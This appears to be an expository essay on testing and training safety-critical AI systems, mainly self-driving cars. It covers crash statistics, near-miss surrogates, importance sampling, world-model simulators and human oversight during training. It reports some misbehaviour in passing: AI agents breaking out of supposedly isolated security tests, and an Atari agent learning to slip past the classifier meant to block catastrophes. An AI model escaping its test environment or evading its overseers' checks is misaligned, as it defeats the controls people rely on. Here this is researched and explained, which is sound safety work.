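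It is still unclear whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too small to detect a difference. At the 2013 national rate, about three people would have died over Waymo's 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles that the zero-death test requires. The IIHS data allow a rough estimate closer to city driving. In those data, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or about 6 times per 271 million miles. Compared with that rate, zero or one fatal crash would be good evidence of an improvement, but two would not quite be enough. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles they studied, but human drivers would have averaged about one over that distance, with a one in three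 chance of none.

All this evidence also came after release. Waymo had no driverless crashes to count before it took the safety driver out, so it had to rely on other evidence.

### The curse of rarity

Rarity makes both measurement and learning harder. In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) explain that dangerous events are so infrequent that most driving data contain almost no information about them. They expect the same problem in medical diagnosis and aviation.

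The reason is that the training algorithm computes how each example in a batch should change the model's parameters, then averages those changes. Suppose only one driving situation in a million is dangerous enough to teach the car anything about avoiding crashes. A batch of 1,000 situations then has about a one in a thousand chance of containing one. The other batches still change the parameters. Their effects on safety cancel out in the long run, but not exactly within a single batch, so each batch adds noise that has nothing to do with crashes. When a batch does contain a dangerous situation, the algorithm averages its contribution with those of 999 irrelevant ones.

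Liu and Feng show that if a fraction ρ of the examples is informative, the variance of the averaged change is at least 1/ρ times what it would be if the algorithm ignored the uninformative examples. With one informative example in a million, the algorithm would need about a million times as much data to get an equally clear signal. The result assumes that individual changes vary about as much in ordinary situations as in dangerous ones, which Liu and Feng consider most plausible early in training. Raising the penalty for a crash doesn't solve the problem, because a heavier penalty strengthens the signal from each crash without making crashes more frequent in the data.

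The obvious remedy is to train mainly on dangerous situations, but this requires finding them first. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, trained a model to recognise when a simulated moon lander or two-legged walker was heading for a critical event. They had more than 10,000 ordinary cases for every critical one. Models trained on such lopsided data tend either to miss dangers or to raise constant false alarms. The team got better results by discarding the plainly safe cases and training on the rest, although both tasks are much simpler than driving in a city. A simulator can also produce dangerous cases more often than they really occur, using a technique called importance sampling, which the next section covers.

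Crash data alone would not be enough, even if engineers had plenty of it. Liu and Feng argue that a car also has to learn from near misses, because otherwise it has only examples of failure and nothing to compare them with.

### Near misses and time to collision

A near miss is an event that came close to causing harm but didn't. Researchers like to count near misses because they are far more common than injuries and nobody gets hurt. Such a count is a surrogate measure, which is something researchers measure in place of the harm itself because it happens more often or is easier to observe.

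The most cautious surrogate for a severe harm is a milder harm of the same kind. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven with trained operators on board, far too few to compare severe crashes but enough to detect moderate to large differences in minor ones. In Waymo's later figures, injury crashes of all kinds fell by 82 per cent and serious ones by 95 per cent, so the milder measure showed the right direction but understated the improvement in serious crashes.

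Time to collision can be measured without a crash. It is the distance between two road users divided by the speed at which they are closing. If a car doing 15 metres per second is 20 metres behind a van doing 5, the gap is closing at 10 metres per second and the time to collision is 2 seconds. The car then brakes, and the time to collision reaches its minimum of 1.2 seconds when the gap is 6 metres and closing at 5 metres per second. Researchers record this minimum, and a common cut-off for a near miss is 1.5 seconds.

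Time to collision assumes that both parties keep their present speeds, so it is undefined for two cars travelling a metre apart at exactly 70 miles an hour, even though they are in danger. It also ignores severity, so a nudge in a car park and a crash that would kill can both have a time to collision of 1.2 seconds.

A near-miss measure can also be wrong if it is calculated from the output of the system it is meant to check. In Tempe, a time to collision calculated from the Uber software's mistaken predictions would have shown little danger until about a second before the impact. An independent sensor or a person reviewing the video has to identify near misses of this kind, because the car's own software does not detect them.

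### From near misses to crashes

Suppose a fleet drives a million miles without a crash and records 400 encounters with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds. Engineers can estimate a crash rate from those 400 encounters using extreme value theory, a branch of statistics they also use to estimate the height of floods higher than any on record.

Let y be how far an encounter went past the cut-off. An encounter that reached 1.2 seconds has y = 0.3, and a crash, where the time to collision reaches zero, has y = 1.5. A theorem from the 1970s shows that, for a very wide range of distributions, excesses past a sufficiently extreme cut-off nearly follow a single family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution:

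P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ reflects how large the excesses typically are. The shape ξ determines how quickly the probability falls as the excesses get larger. When ξ is positive, very large excesses remain fairly likely. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), and when it is negative, the excesses have an upper limit.

Suppose σ = 0.3 seconds and ξ = −0.1 fit the 400 encounters best. The chance that a near miss becomes a crash is then (1 − 0.1 × 1.5/0.3)¹⁰ = 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. At 400 near misses per million miles, we would expect about one crash every 2.6 million miles, even though the fleet has not yet hit anybody.

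The estimate is very sensitive to ξ. With 400 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.045. Moving ξ two standard errors either way, and refitting σ, gives rates from about one crash per 90 million miles to more than one per million miles. The 400 near misses therefore leave the rate uncertain by a factor of about a hundred, whereas 100 real crashes would have fixed it to within 10 per cent. More near misses would narrow the range, and they are easy to collect.

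Predicting crashes from near misses also assumes that crashes are extreme cases of the same process, and more data would not make that assumption true. In most near misses, somebody brakes or swerves in time, but a crash may happen because nobody reacted at all, as when Uber's operator was looking at her phone. If the 400 encounters include none like that, no curve fitted to them will predict such crashes.

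### When the surrogate improves and more people die

Near misses can be counted in place of harmful incidents only if both have the same causes. They probably did in Tempe, where each earlier encounter with someone crossing mid-block tested the same software that later failed to recognise Herzberg.

The best-known case of a substitute measure failing comes from medicine. Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and those with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the beats, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed them to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they did. Researchers gave patients the drugs, kept those whose extra beats diminished, and then randomly assigned those patients to stay on the drug or switch to a placebo. After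 an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

The usual explanation is that the extra beats were mostly a sign of a damaged heart. The drugs suppressed the beats, as intended, but did not heal the damage, and in some patients they also set off a different, fatal disturbance of the rhythm. Extra beats still predicted death in untreated patients, but they stopped being a guide once doctors began to suppress them. Finding this out took 89 deaths, somewhat more than the roughly 70 normally needed to detect a twofold difference.

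Engineers who train a car to avoid near misses run a similar risk. A car can keep its time to collision high by braking hard at every uncertain shape in the road. It will then have fewer near misses in front, but drivers behind will hit it more often. Waymo seems to have avoided this problem so far. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles hit its cars from behind 40 per cent less often than they hit human-driven cars, although the uncertainty interval just includes no difference. Jang found no sign that abrupt braking was causing the rear-end crashes.

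The ratio of near misses to deaths is also hard to carry over from people to machines. Speeding, alcohol and unfastened seat belts are major reasons that a human driver's ordinary mistake becomes fatal, and Waymo designed its cars to remove those causes. Deaths in driverless car crashes will more often have other causes, which may be related differently to everyday near misses.

In a hospital, the available near misses are often model errors that a doctor noticed and corrected. They are a biased sample, because the errors that reach patients are the ones doctors overlook. In counselling, even defining a near miss is hard. The trial on Koko measured how many people reported using a crisis service. This is a sensible surrogate for safety, but using it assumes that the service helps the particular people whom the messages persuaded to use it.

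Researchers can test whether near misses and injuries share causes by checking whether they rise and fall together across cities, software versions or treatments. This requires some count of injuries. Waymo has about 180 injury crashes to use, but a chatbot company that never learns what happened to its users has no injury data to compare with its near misses.

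## Simulating dangerous situations

Near misses can be collected only from a fleet that is already driving among people, whereas a simulator lets engineers test without people nearby. A simulator is a program that calculates what happens next from a starting situation and the actions of the system under test. In a driving simulator, the tested software receives a description of a virtual street many times a second and steers a virtual car along it. If the car hits a virtual pedestrian, nobody gets hurt, and the engineers can change the software and replay the same situation.

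Simulation protects people only if the system cannot act outside the test. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had broken into real organisations' computer systems during security tests believed to be isolated.

A simulator can produce crashes that appear in no record, because a rare crash often happens when several more common events coincide. Suppose that a pedestrian steps out between parked cars in one encounter in 1,000, that low sun dazzles the camera in one in 100, and that the road is slippery in one in 10. If these events are unrelated, all three coincide once in a million encounters. Engineers can measure each event in ordinary traffic without harming anyone, then simulate what happens when they combine.

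Engineers use simulators to find failures, to estimate how often failures would occur, and to train systems. A crude simulator may be enough for finding failures, because an engineer who sees a virtual crash can check whether the same mistake could happen on a real street. Estimating a crash rate accurately requires a simulator in which events occur about as often as they do on real roads. Training also needs realism, because a system rewarded for its performance in a simulator can learn tricks that exploit the simulator's errors.

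### Importance sampling

The simplest way to estimate a crash rate is to simulate ordinary traffic and count the crashes. The relative error is about 1/√k after k crashes, so an estimate with a 10 per cent error needs about 100 crashes. If one run in a million ends in a crash, that requires about 100 million runs, or about 190 years of computing at a minute per run.

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by drawing dangerous situations more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in ordinary traffic and q(x) its probability in the test. Let I(x) be 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. After N runs drawn from q, the estimated crash rate is

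(1/N) × Σ I(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

The weight of a run is p/q. Suppose the engineers make every crash situation 10,000 times as frequent, so that one run in 100 ends in a crash. Each crash then has a weight of 1/10,000. They still need about 100 crashes, but these take only 10,000 runs. The estimated crash probability is 100 × (1/10,000) / 10,000, or one in a million.

The estimate is right on average as long as q gives some chance to every situation that could end in a crash. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2019) describes the ideal q, which draws only crashes, in their true proportions. Every weight would then equal the crash rate, so a single run would give the exact answer. Nobody can build this q without already knowing the crash rate, but engineers can try to approximate it. Sarkar and Czarnecki modelled drivers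 who cut in front of another car and searched for the driving style most likely to cause a crash. Their estimate was roughly 10,000 times as efficient as simulating ordinary traffic.

The method works best when the weights are constant. Suppose that cars cutting in cause half of all crashes and pedestrians stepping out cause the other half, and that the engineers make only the cut-ins more frequent. Their 10,000 runs will contain about 100 cut-in crashes, and in 99.5 per cent of tests they will contain no pedestrian crashes. The engineers will then report half the true rate, with a margin of error of 10 per cent that looks sound. In the other 0.5 per cent of tests, a pedestrian crash occurs with a weight of about 1, and the estimate rises to roughly a hundred times the true rate. The estimates still average out to the true rate over many tests, but any single estimate is wrong by a factor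 of about two or more.

Long scenes make the weights less stable. A scene's weight is the product of many ratios, one for each decision by another driver. If each ratio typically differs from 1 by 10 per cent, the product over 1,000 decisions has a variance of about 21,000, so a few runs dominate the estimate. As Liu and Feng note, this is why most earlier tests of this kind covered only short scenes with few road users.

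### The likeliest path to a failure

Engineers often want to see an example of a failure before they estimate how often it happens. Adaptive stress testing, which Koren and colleagues applied to driving in 2018, searches for the most probable failure. A program trained by reinforcement learning controls everything in the simulation that is left to chance, such as a pedestrian's steps and the noise in a sensor. It receives a large penalty if the run ends without a failure, and a smaller penalty for each disturbance, equal to the negative logarithm of the disturbance's probability. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the failure with the smallest total penalty is the most probable one. A crash that requires a 1-in-100 swerve and a 1-in-1,000 sensor error has a probability of 1 in 100,000, so it receives a smaller total penalty than a crash that requires three separate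 1-in-100 events, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000,000.

The search returns a path and its probability, which is not the overall failure rate, because a hundred other paths may each be slightly less probable but together far more probable. The search can also return crashes that no driver could have avoided, such as one in which a speeding lorry hits a stationary car. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) suggests a way to filter these out. Engineers restart the simulation one reaction time before the crash with a modified driving policy, and keep the original crash only if the modified policy avoids it.

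### Neural bridge sampling

Engineers need to know how often and in what ways a self-driving car fails on city streets, since it is easy to show that it can fail somehow. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) gives a method for estimating this, even without knowing in advance which situations cause failures.

They start with a safety score f(x), such as the smallest distance between the car and a pedestrian, and count a failure when the score falls to a threshold γ. They then build a series of distributions that lead gradually from ordinary traffic to failures:

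ρₖ(x) = ρ₀(x) × exp(−βₖ × max(0, f(x) − γ))

Here ρ₀ describes ordinary traffic. When β is zero, the distribution is still ρ₀. As β grows, safe runs become less likely, until almost only failures remain. Sinha described this series of distributions to VentureBeat as a "ladder toward the failure regions". Each step multiplies the total probability by a modest fraction, and the failure rate is essentially the product of these fractions. If each fraction is a tenth, which is easy to estimate accurately, six steps reach a failure rate of one in a million. Between steps, the program keeps more of the dangerous runs and nudges them towards lower scores. Neural networks transform neighbouring distributions so that they overlap more, which makes the estimate of each fraction more accurate.

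In one experiment the team compared two designs for a rocket that lands upright, using 100 numbers to describe the wind. The safer design missed its landing pad about 23 times in a million. With at most 100,000 simulations, the new method had a typical error of 10 per cent, compared with 105 per cent for plain simulation.

Two other experiments show what ordinary tests can miss. Two learned racing programs had almost identical average scores, 903 and 899, but one had disastrous runs about 25 times in a million and the other about 10, although these rates are less certain. The team also tested a controller that other researchers had mathematically proved would drive a toy car up a hill from any starting position in a given range, provided that the car began at rest. When the team gave the car a slight random starting speed, which the proof didn't cover, the controller failed about 16 times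 in a million.

### Dense reinforcement learning

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) shows how to apply importance sampling to long drives in busy traffic. The virtual cars normally behave like drivers in recorded traffic. At selected moments, a neural network sets the probability that selected cars make a hostile maneuver, such as cutting in front of the tested car. All other decisions keep their natural probabilities, so their ratios are exactly 1 and the weight stays manageable.

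The network learns when to intervene through reinforcement learning. It trains on runs drawn under a fixed rule and loses points for each crash in proportion to the crash's weight. It can reduce this loss only by making that crash more probable in the test, which lowers the weight. When the network drew its own training runs instead, the resulting test underestimated the crash rate.

Crashes are so rare that the network learns nothing about them from most moments of driving, a problem called the curse of rarity. The team deleted those moments from the training data and joined the dangerous ones together, which is why they call the method dense. In an experiment on causing crashes, this removed 99.3 per cent of the time steps. The dense version learned the task, on which ordinary reinforcement learning had made no progress.

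Ordinary testing needed 190 million simulated runs of 400 metres to estimate the crash rate on a two-lane motorway to within 30 per cent. The new method needed about 91,000, which is 2,100 times fewer. The team also put a real Lincoln saloon, running the open-source driving software Autoware, on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual cars. The method reached the same precision after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, whereas ordinary testing would have needed more than 20 million. The team reports that its method is between a thousand and a hundred thousand times faster overall.

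### World models

In the simulators described so far, people write the rules or fit a statistical model of traffic. Several groups have since turned to world models, neural networks trained on video to generate what a car's cameras would record next, given the scene so far and the car's next move. Waymo (2026) announced one in February, built on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied set of videos, so it can generate scenes that Waymo's fleet has never recorded, including a tornado and an elephant on the road. Waymo trained it further to produce the output of lidar, the laser sensor its cars use to measure distance. Engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, move other road users, or simulate what would have happened in a recorded drive if the car had not yielded.

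That last use is hard with recordings alone. If other road users only repeat their recorded movements, the car behind may drive into a tested car that brakes earlier than the original did. *CausalDrive* (2026) calls these "ghost" collisions and reports significantly fewer of them in its world model, where traffic can respond. Fewer collisions do not by themselves prove that the simulation is realistic, because virtual drivers that yield too readily would also reduce them.

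A world model can also drift away from real recordings over a long scene. In *HelloWorld* (2026), a driving model chooses its next move based on generated images, and the world model generates the next images from that move and its own earlier output, so each step can take both models further away. *HelloWorld* trains its world model to handle its own output, but early errors can still grow over many steps.

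Most published checks compare how generated scenes look and behave with recorded ones. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) reports that a driving program planned almost the same path from generated images as from the originals, with endpoints four seconds ahead differing by a median of 15 centimetres. The decision to go or stop agreed in 99 per cent of frames. These results are good evidence that the images are faithful to the originals, although the remaining 1 per cent could matter greatly if it falls in the dangerous moments. The test does not show how other road users would react, because in that simulator they only repeat their recorded movements.

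*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) compares generated crashes with real ones. Its system, CrashSim, came closer than competing methods to matching real crash types, reaction times and braking. This makes the crashes more useful for finding failures, but a realistic-looking crash can still occur far too often or too rarely in the simulation. Waymo's announcement shows many striking scenes but includes no comparison with real crashes.

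Developers have also begun training driving policies inside world models. *CausalDrive* and *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) report safer driving after this training, but both measured the improvement in simulation, so neither shows that the policy would hit fewer people on real roads.

### Replaying fatal crashes

Engineers can simulate real fatal accidents instead of inventing dangerous situations. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) began with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017, and found 72 that suited the method. An outside engineering firm, which did not know the purpose of the work, reconstructed each crash from police reports, photographs and other evidence. The researchers then ran 91 simulations, each replacing one human driver with Waymo's software.

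When the researchers replaced the driver with the software, they timed the car's approach so that it and the other party would collide if neither reacted. Otherwise, a car that obeyed the speed limit might have arrived a few seconds later and missed the crash. They also started the car so far back that its sensors could not yet detect the other party. The other party never braked or swerved in the simulation, which probably made the test harder than reality.

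In 52 simulations, the software replaced the driver whose unexpected move had started the crash. It avoided every crash, for example by staying in its lane or stopping at red lights. This is only modest evidence, since Waymo designed the software to do these things. The 39 simulations in which it had to respond to someone else's mistake are more informative. It avoided 32 crashes, made 4 less severe, and left 3 unchanged, in all of which another car hit it from behind. In one of the 4 less severe crashes, the impact speed fell from 51 to 29 miles an hour and the estimated risk of serious injury fell from 29 to 12 per cent.

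The set includes only crashes that the human drivers failed to avoid, so the humans necessarily score zero. *Collision avoidance effectiveness* describes how Waymo later ran some of the same crashes with a model of a human driver for comparison. The modelled human drives as the software did until the danger appears, so the comparison covers only the emergency response.

Scanlon and colleagues list several other limits. They simulated one version of each crash even where the evidence allowed others, assumed average sensor performance, and mostly had no record of the surrounding traffic. Most importantly, humans had caused all of the crashes. An automated car may fail in ways that no human driver does, and a set of human crashes will not include those failures.

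### The gap between simulator and world

Any simulator can produce only the failures that its makers thought of or that its data allow, and its errors carry over into any rate estimated with it. Sinha and colleagues assume that their distribution of situations matches the real one, and warn that a mismatch could cause overconfidence. Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, but only in the sense that, on average, they match the result of a much longer test in the same simulated traffic.

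Running more simulations doesn't correct errors in how the simulator models people's behavior. If virtual pedestrians step out once in 10,000 encounters and real ones once in 1,000, the estimated rate of such crashes will be about ten times too low however many simulations are run. Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed but leaves this error in place.

A simulator could easily have left out the failure that mattered in the Tempe crash. Uber's software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, so a simulator that supplied the correct label would probably have shown the car braking for her. Tests that supply correct labels are common because they take few resources. *TeraSim* (2025), for example, gave Autoware's planning software perfect information about its surroundings and estimated that it would crash once every 240 miles, about 2,000 times as often as an average human driver.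 Some of that difference may come from the planner and some from the simulator, but we can't tell how much without a record of the planner's driving on real roads.

Even with the right kinds of events, a simulator can get their frequency badly wrong. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) compares two descriptions of how far drivers stray from their expected behaviour: a bell curve, under which very large deviations almost never happen, and a power law, under which they are rare but much more common. The bell-curve simulation consistently produced significantly fewer crashes than real traffic does, while the power-law version matched real crash rates for both human and automated drivers. This result is encouraging, and comparing crash rates is a more direct check than comparing images, but a simulator can match the total and still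 produce too many crashes of one kind and too few of another.

### Checking a simulator without more crashes

The data a simulator needs are often harmless to collect. Engineers can learn how often people step out between parked cars by filming a street, without sending a test car down it. Measuring a rare behaviour may still take millions of observations, but collecting them puts nobody at risk from the system. This is probably the best reason, at least for driving, to doubt the argument's third premise, that nothing harmless provides the same information. It is a weaker reason where the danger depends on how a person responds to the system itself, as in counselling, where language models playing patients serve as the simulator.

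Engineers can also compare simulated near misses with real ones. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) gives an invented example in which 500 road scenarios produce 17 near misses (3.4 per cent) and 2,000 simulated ones produce 45 (2.25 per cent). Near misses are therefore about a third rarer in the simulator. The paper's measure of agreement is 0.83, below the required 0.95. But with only 17 near misses, the real rate is uncertain by about a quarter, so the difference could be chance, and the engineers would need more road data to decide. Even a perfect match would reveal little about crashes that have different causes from near misses.

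Another option is to simulate as little as possible. When a test driver takes over from Waymo's software, engineers can simulate the few seconds that would have followed if the driver hadn't. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, this can be much more realistic than an entirely artificial scene, because everything up to the takeover really happened. Engineers still have to guess how the other people would have reacted, and the method covers only dangers that arose while a human was supervising.

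Tests on a closed track replace the simulated car with a real one, including its brakes, tyres and computing delays. But in the experiments of Feng and colleagues, the surrounding traffic was still virtual, so the track tests could not correct errors in the model of how people drive. The team mainly varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, and left weather and other conditions for later work. Engineers can add rain or a motorised dummy to a track test, but the test will still omit hazards they haven't anticipated.

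The most direct check of a simulated crash rate would be to compare it with real crashes, and Waymo has now had enough of them for this to be useful. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts 648 crashes between June 2025 and April 2026, with 254 in San Francisco, 186 in Los Angeles, 134 in Phoenix and 74 in Austin. Waymo could simulate the same miles in each city and publish how many crashes of each type its simulator predicts. The comparison would hurt nobody because those crashes have already happened, but a company preparing its first release has no such record.

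## Training a system without letting it make the dangerous mistakes

A car can learn from hitting virtual pedestrians in a simulator, but when part of its training has to take place among real people, engineers need a way to prevent such mistakes. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not provide one. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) explains that a system learning by trial and error must try a catastrophic action, or a similar one, before it learns to avoid it, unless it has some other knowledge of the consequences.

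Safe exploration means avoiding harmful actions while learning by trial and error. Researchers differ on how strict this should be. Saunders and colleagues allow no catastrophes, even at the start of training, and define a catastrophe as an action that a human overseer would find unacceptable in any circumstances. Under this standard, a self-driving car in training may drive too slowly but must not hit a pedestrian. Other researchers require only that the average amount of harm stay below a limit.

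### Safe results and safe learning

The usual way to set such a limit is constrained reinforcement learning, which gives actions a cost as well as a reward:

maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ d

E is the average over everything that might happen under the policy. For a car, the reward might be progress along the route and the cost might be 1 for each collision, so d is the average number of collisions allowed per trip.

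The limit applies to the policy that training produces. A standard algorithm trains the policy to maximise reward − λ × (cost − d), where d is the limit and λ is the weight given to cost. After each round, it raises λ if the cost was above d and lowers λ if the cost was below. The weight therefore rises only after the policy has broken the limit, and lowering it once the policy complies can let the policy drift back over the limit.

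In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to be more helpful while trying to keep its harmlessness score above a threshold. With a standard algorithm, 43.5 per cent of the versions produced during training fell below the threshold. This matters if people use or evaluate those versions, so the researchers propose a stricter definition of safe exploration. It requires every policy that the algorithm runs to collect data to meet the limits, including the slightly altered copies it runs to find out which changes help.

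Their own algorithm maximises helpfulness + η × log(margin), where the margin is the distance between the harmlessness score and the threshold. The slope of log(margin) is 1/margin, so the push away from the threshold is 50 times as strong at a margin of 0.01 as at 0.5. The algorithm also uses a cautious estimate of the margin and takes steps small enough that the margin cannot shrink by more than half in one step. In the same experiment, no version of the model fell below the threshold. Helpfulness rose from 2.39 to 2.74, compared with 2.94 for the standard algorithm. The evidence is preliminary because the team adjusted only eight of the model's parameters and used scoring programs instead of human judges.

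The guarantee requires a starting policy that the developers already know is within the limits. It also covers only averages. If one conversation in 1,000 is with a suicidal person, and the limit allows harm in one conversation in 1,000, a chatbot could harm every suicidal user and still comply.

Setting the limit to zero would remove this loophole. Measured harm cannot be negative, so an average of zero means no harm at all. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues for a zero limit on the ground that any higher one assumes an arbitrary level of acceptable risk. But a policy that must cause no harm by the end of training can still cause harm while it is learning, so engineers need a way to stop harmful actions during training.

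### A person who blocks dangerous actions

The simplest protection is a person who watches the system and blocks dangerous actions. In Saunders and colleagues' method, the person sees the situation and the system's proposed action. If the action would be catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one and the system receives a penalty. The computer records each situation, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it. Engineers then train a classifier on these records to imitate the person's decisions. Once the classifier performs well on records held back for testing, it permanently replaces the person.

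The team tried this on three Atari games, with a person overseeing the first four and a half hours of training. The team counted certain events as catastrophes, such as moving the paddle too near the bottom of the screen in Pong or shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders. In both games the system learned to play well without causing a catastrophe, whereas a system without oversight caused more than ten thousand. The Pong classifier even blocked a system that the team had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

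Penalizing dangerous actions without blocking them didn't work as well. In Pong, the team gave one system a penalty larger than anything it could gain in a game, but the system never completely stopped entering the forbidden zone. Once it had mostly stopped, its recent experience contained few examples of the mistake, and further training undid what it had learned. The probability it gave to the forbidden move kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten. This supports the point in the tutorial *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that safety is not merely another term in the reward.

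In Road Runner, where a catastrophe meant dying on the first level, the method reduced deaths fiftyfold but did not eliminate them. A player who dies at the right moment repeats part of that level, which is an easier way to score than playing the next one. An early version of the classifier blocked the usual ways of doing this. After 16 million frames, the system learned to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, where the classifier did not recognise the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, and the retrained classifier cut the death rate by a factor of 20. When a catastrophe brings a reward, a system that learns by trial and error is in effect searching for cases that the classifier misses.

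Saunders and colleagues also estimated how much human work the method needs:

time = seconds per decision × situations per attempted catastrophe × attempted catastrophes needed

For Pong this was 0.8 seconds per situation × 166 situations per attempted catastrophe × 120 examples, or a little over four hours. Attempts were that frequent because the system was a beginner. After it had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted them only about once every 100,000 situations, and at that rate collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, where the system might need 100 million frames to reach all the dangerous ledges, the estimate was at least a year. The curse of rarity that affects crash data therefore affects this method too, since a safer system gives the classifier fewer attempted catastrophes to learn from.

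With a car, the person also has to act in time. Each decision in Pong took 0.8 seconds, and a car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 12 metres in that time. The method works best for catastrophes that a person can still prevent at the last moment, but some crashes become unavoidable well before the last moment.

A chatbot's replies can be delayed, so a counsellor could approve every draft, much as Koko's users could edit or reject GPT-3's messages. But if each draft takes 30 seconds to read and one in 10,000 is dangerous, collecting 120 dangerous drafts would take 10,000 hours. A real classifier would probably need far more than 120, because dangerous advice is much more varied than entering a forbidden strip of the screen. Some harms also build up over months, as when a user comes to rely on the chatbot and stops seeing friends, so no single draft would give a counsellor a reason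 to object.

The overseer must recognise a catastrophe before it happens, and nobody sees what a blocked action would have done. If the counsellor wrongly believes that asking about suicide is dangerous, she will block the question every time, and the classifier will learn to block it too.

In most later work, a person takes control temporarily instead of approving every action. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, trained a real ground vehicle this way. When the person takes over, the algorithm assigns a value of +1 to the person's action and −1 to the action the vehicle would have taken, then spreads these values to related situations. Takeovers become rarer as the vehicle's driving approaches the person's, but the researchers acknowledge that constant supervision is a heavy burden. In *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), an expert driving program takes over instead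 of a person, and the driving model also trains on the moments before each takeover so it can learn to react sooner. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a learned program that decides when to intervene, what to do and when to return control, but even after nine years of research on reducing the human labour, it still keeps a person ready to take over if the program fails.

### Judging behaviour that never happens

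People can also judge dangerous behaviour without the system ever carrying it out. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced a method called ReQueST, which has four steps:

1. Engineers record movements through the environment and train a world model to predict what each action leads to.
2. A program uses the world model to compose imaginary episodes.
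3. A person labels each moment of an episode as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Engineers train a reward model on the labels, and repeat the process until the person is satisfied. The system then uses both models to plan its actions.

The choice of episodes matters because the person's time is limited. The program looks for episodes on which several copies of the reward model disagree, and for episodes unlike any the person has already labelled. It also looks for the episodes with the highest predicted rewards, because some will be failures wrongly rated as successes, and for those with the lowest, to collect examples of danger. A setting controls how unrealistic an episode may be, according to the world model. In a car-racing game, the method worked best with realistic episodes.

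In the team's main safety test, a point had to reach a goal on a square map without entering a trap. It started far from the trap in training and close to it in the final test. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position without visiting one, and its point never entered the trap. Systems that learned only from real movements in training had no data about the trap and failed 75 per cent of the time. The researchers had designed the task so that freely imagined positions would reveal the trap, and a program with access to the right answers did the labelling. ReQueST also learned its world model from random movements, which could themselves be dangerous in a real environment.

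*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested the method with real people. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring a virtual arena, with instructions to avoid falling off its edge. The team trained a world model on these explorations and used it to generate short videos. Contractors then spent another 10 hours drawing a curve for each of 700 videos to show how well things were going at each moment, with negative values near the edge. The system then had to collect three apples in the arena.

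Over the whole of training, the ReQueST system fell between 3 and 20 times less often than a standard system that learned by trial and error. The standard system had to fall more than 900 times before it learned not to. It collected all three apples, though, while the ReQueST system averaged two. The contractors' mistakes caused all the falls during ReQueST's training.

Because of those mistakes, the world model's training data included some falls, so the team repeated the whole process without the recordings that contained falls. This made no significant difference to how safely the final system behaved. This result is the most direct evidence here that a system can learn to avoid a catastrophe without data from one, although the catastrophe was simple and took place in a virtual arena.

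The method depends on people recognising danger and, to some extent, on the system passing through nearly unsafe states before it reaches unsafe ones. Walking towards an edge gives plenty of warning. Rahtz and colleagues contrast this with a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where a single movement of the gripper can make a safe state unsafe. They suggest letting the robot practise with plastic cups and hoping that it applies the lesson to porcelain.

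Driving suits the method fairly well, because a car usually comes close to a pedestrian before hitting one, and almost anyone can label the danger in a video. The world models that companies now train on driving video could supply the imaginary episodes. But a model trained only on safe driving must still predict how a car moves in a skid, and errors in that prediction would mislead the people labelling the videos.

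Chatbot developers already use part of this method: they commonly train language models on people's ratings of replies that no user has received. For example, giving away belongings can be a warning sign of suicide, so a counsellor can mark a reply as dangerous if it congratulates someone who has done this on their tidy home. The chatbot can then learn from the mistake without anyone dying. However, simulating a conversation also requires predicting the user's next message, and a model of a person in crisis is much harder to check than a model of a virtual arena. A harmless-looking reply may also be dangerous because of something the user has never mentioned.

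### Good examples and bad examples

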